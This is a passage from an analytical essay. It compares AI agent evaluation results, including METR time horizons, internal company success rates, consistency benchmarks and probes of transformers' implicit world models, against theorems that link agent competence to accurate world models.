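The best-known measurements of how well AI agents handle long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has skilled people attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The agent then attempts each task in six separate runs, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

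*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour.

If the best possible agent always succeeds, a success rate of 50% means a regret of exactly 1/2. Cifuentes's theorem for agents that randomise and Lu and colleagues' certification of single transitions both require $\delta$ below 1/2, so neither applies. If the best possible agent succeeds only 80% of the time, the same success rate means a regret of 0.375, which is within the limit. Nobody knows the best possible success rate for each task, but it is probably close to 1 for most of METR's tasks, because METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified.

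An agent can achieve a regret of 1/2 on the theorems' either-or bets by tossing a coin, but it can't complete a software task that takes a skilled person 27 hours by guessing at random. A 50% success rate on such tasks is therefore strong evidence that the agent knows a great deal, even though none of the theorems lets us derive an error bound from that rate.

The 50% is also an average over very different tasks. METR tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded on every run for about a third of them, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it cannot do the tasks it always failed, its regret on them is 1, and no uniform bound below 1 holds at this length. Six runs are too few to establish the success rate on any one task, though. An agent that passes all six could still have a 39% chance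 of failing the next run.

### How quickly the horizon shrinks

Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures for the model as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR's curve is logistic, so the log odds of success fall linearly with the log of task length. These two figures determine the line, and extending it gives a rough estimate of the horizon at still higher success rates.

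| Success rate | Regret if the best agent always succeeds | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 0.2 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 0.05 | about 2 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | 0.01 | about 7 seconds (extrapolated) |

The last two rows should not be taken literally. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. If 1% of tasks are impossible because they were set up wrong, even a perfect agent cannot score above 99%. But the table shows how much the length of task an agent can do depends on the tolerance.

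Newer models also do much better at 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours, about nine times that of Claude Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. The table therefore no longer shows what the best models can do.

Long horizons are also hard to measure precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and its November update added longer tasks.

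*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same for 300 tasks, enough to put the failure rate below 1% if the agent passed them all, would take 19,200 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time work for one person.

### Working hours are neither steps nor sub-goals

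METR stresses that its time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run by itself, so the 27 hours can't be used as the horizon $H$ or the goal depth $n$ in the theorems. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Two agents with the same 27-hour horizon could take very different numbers of steps.

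Goal depth tracks working time even less closely. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The bets in the recovery proof are this kind of repetition. An agent that has to try the same transition 1,000 times has a goal of depth 2,001, even if each try is trivial. Conversely, a 27-hour debugging task can have a depth of one if the only goal is for the program to eventually pass all its tests.

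A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can plan and recover from mistakes, but it doesn't determine the accuracy of the world model that the recovery theorem would guarantee. Determining that would take a separate test in which the agent repeats chosen transitions and bets on how often they will work. METR deliberately leaves such repetition out of its tasks because it could be split among many workers.

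### Strong at some tasks and weak at others

Data from inside AI companies show that agents' competence varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By type of work, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

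If the best possible agent always succeeds at these tasks, the average regret is 0.21 for monitoring and 0.75 for the last kind of code. A uniform $\delta$ for these tasks would have to be at least 0.75, and probably higher, since each figure is an average. That is too high for the theorems that require $\delta$ below 1/2. For deterministic agents, the theorem of Richens and colleagues would still guarantee an error of at most about 0.20 at a depth of 50, but OpenAI's figures are for research tasks, not the goals in that theorem.

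Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated, which makes the agents' regret look higher than it is. If a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks were impossible, agents that completed 46% of all tasks would have completed 57.5% of the possible ones. This adjustment alone would lower their average regret from 0.54 to 0.425, which is below one half.

Naam, a technology commentator, uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI agents can handle in practice. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real internal work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after allowing for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The OpenAI figure is plausible, because a logistic curve through the company's published rates of 46% and 35% reaches 80% at about 16 minutes even without that allowance.

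Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on skilled people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster, so nine minutes of an expert's work could correspond to an hour and a half on METR's scale. Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. Whatever the size of the gap, a benchmark with clear instructions and automatic scoring supports a claim about average competence on tasks of that type, and extending the claim to everyday work requires separate evidence.

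Agents do worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results alone make it hard to defend the claim that agents are uniformly competent at everything a skilled person can do, but a theorem about a narrower family of tasks could still apply.

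### Right once and right every time

Uniform competence might be easier to find on easy tasks. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary questions with text and images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark measures whether a model answers such questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time.

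*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

The difference between the two scores shows how the mistakes are spread. A model that always failed on the same 3% of questions, and only on those, would score 97% by both measures. The consistent score of 86% means that this model sometimes fails on about 14% of the questions. If the variants are as hard as the originals, a total failure rate of 3% means that it fails on those questions about 21% of the time, on average. So the model usually gets even these questions right, but an evaluator cannot rely on any particular answer.

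This doesn't quite settle whether the models are uniformly competent, because the consistency test is stricter in one respect. A model with a 10% chance of failing on every question meets a uniform bound of $\delta = 0.1$, but it gets five tries in a row right on only 59% of questions. But a model that always gets a variant wrong has a regret of 1 on that variant, however well it does on the original. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to measure the success rate on each variant over many tries.

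Each capability also has only about 27 questions. Even a perfect record on 27 random questions would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in ten. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the set is not a random sample of everyday use. Google is also inviting people to submit everyday questions that current models still fail.

Searching for failures in this way suits the uniform premise much better than random testing does, because a single goal with regret above $\delta$ refutes the premise. But a search that finds no failures proves uniform competence only if it covered every goal. Even a perfect score would not meet the premise of the recovery theorem, since answering a question about a picture doesn't require the model to steer an environment through a series of sub-goals.

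### Good directions from a bad map

Researchers can also test the conclusion directly by looking for an accurate world model in a system that performs well. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The trained models gave valid directions for new trips nearly every time.

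Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models' directions fitted a single street map. On such a map, two partial routes with the same destination have exactly the same valid continuations if they lead to the same junction, and different sets of valid continuations if they don't. The models often violated these rules. When the researchers drew the map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist. Forced detours also made the models much less reliable.

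The models were competent on average over ordinary trips, but not uniformly across starting points. After a forced wrong turn, the model still has the ordinary task of getting from one junction to another, but it has to continue a route unlike those in its training data. Such cases hardly affect its score on a normal test. But forcing 1% of turns at random on 50-turn routes puts at least one forced turn in 39% of the routes.

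The result doesn't contradict the recovery theorem, which assumes competence on many different goals. To reach a destination, a model needs only one valid route from each junction, so it can be wrong about all the other streets and still succeed. The theorem's bets prevent this by making the agent compare chances for each transition. The result is also consistent with Nayebi's memory theorem, which requires an agent to distinguish histories that call for different bets but allows it to treat equivalent histories differently.

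Partial competence can still support a partial model. Lu and colleagues' certificates rest on this idea, and Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs*. An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible, such as pulling a drawer open by its handle. A robot that only has to open drawers could do its job well with an accurate model of handles and no model of the kitchen's wiring.

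In later work, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained on the orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces between the bodies, to see whether its force predictions would follow Newton's law of gravity. They did not, and the formulas that best fitted these predictions made little physical sense.

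None of the selection theorems covers this system, because it predicts positions but does not pursue goals or choose actions. Even if a theorem did cover it, the result would not contradict that theorem. The recovery theorems guarantee accurate transition probabilities, and a model that predicts the next position well already has something close to these for familiar orbits. The theorems do not guarantee that the agent stores this knowledge as a simple law or can apply it to a different kind of question.
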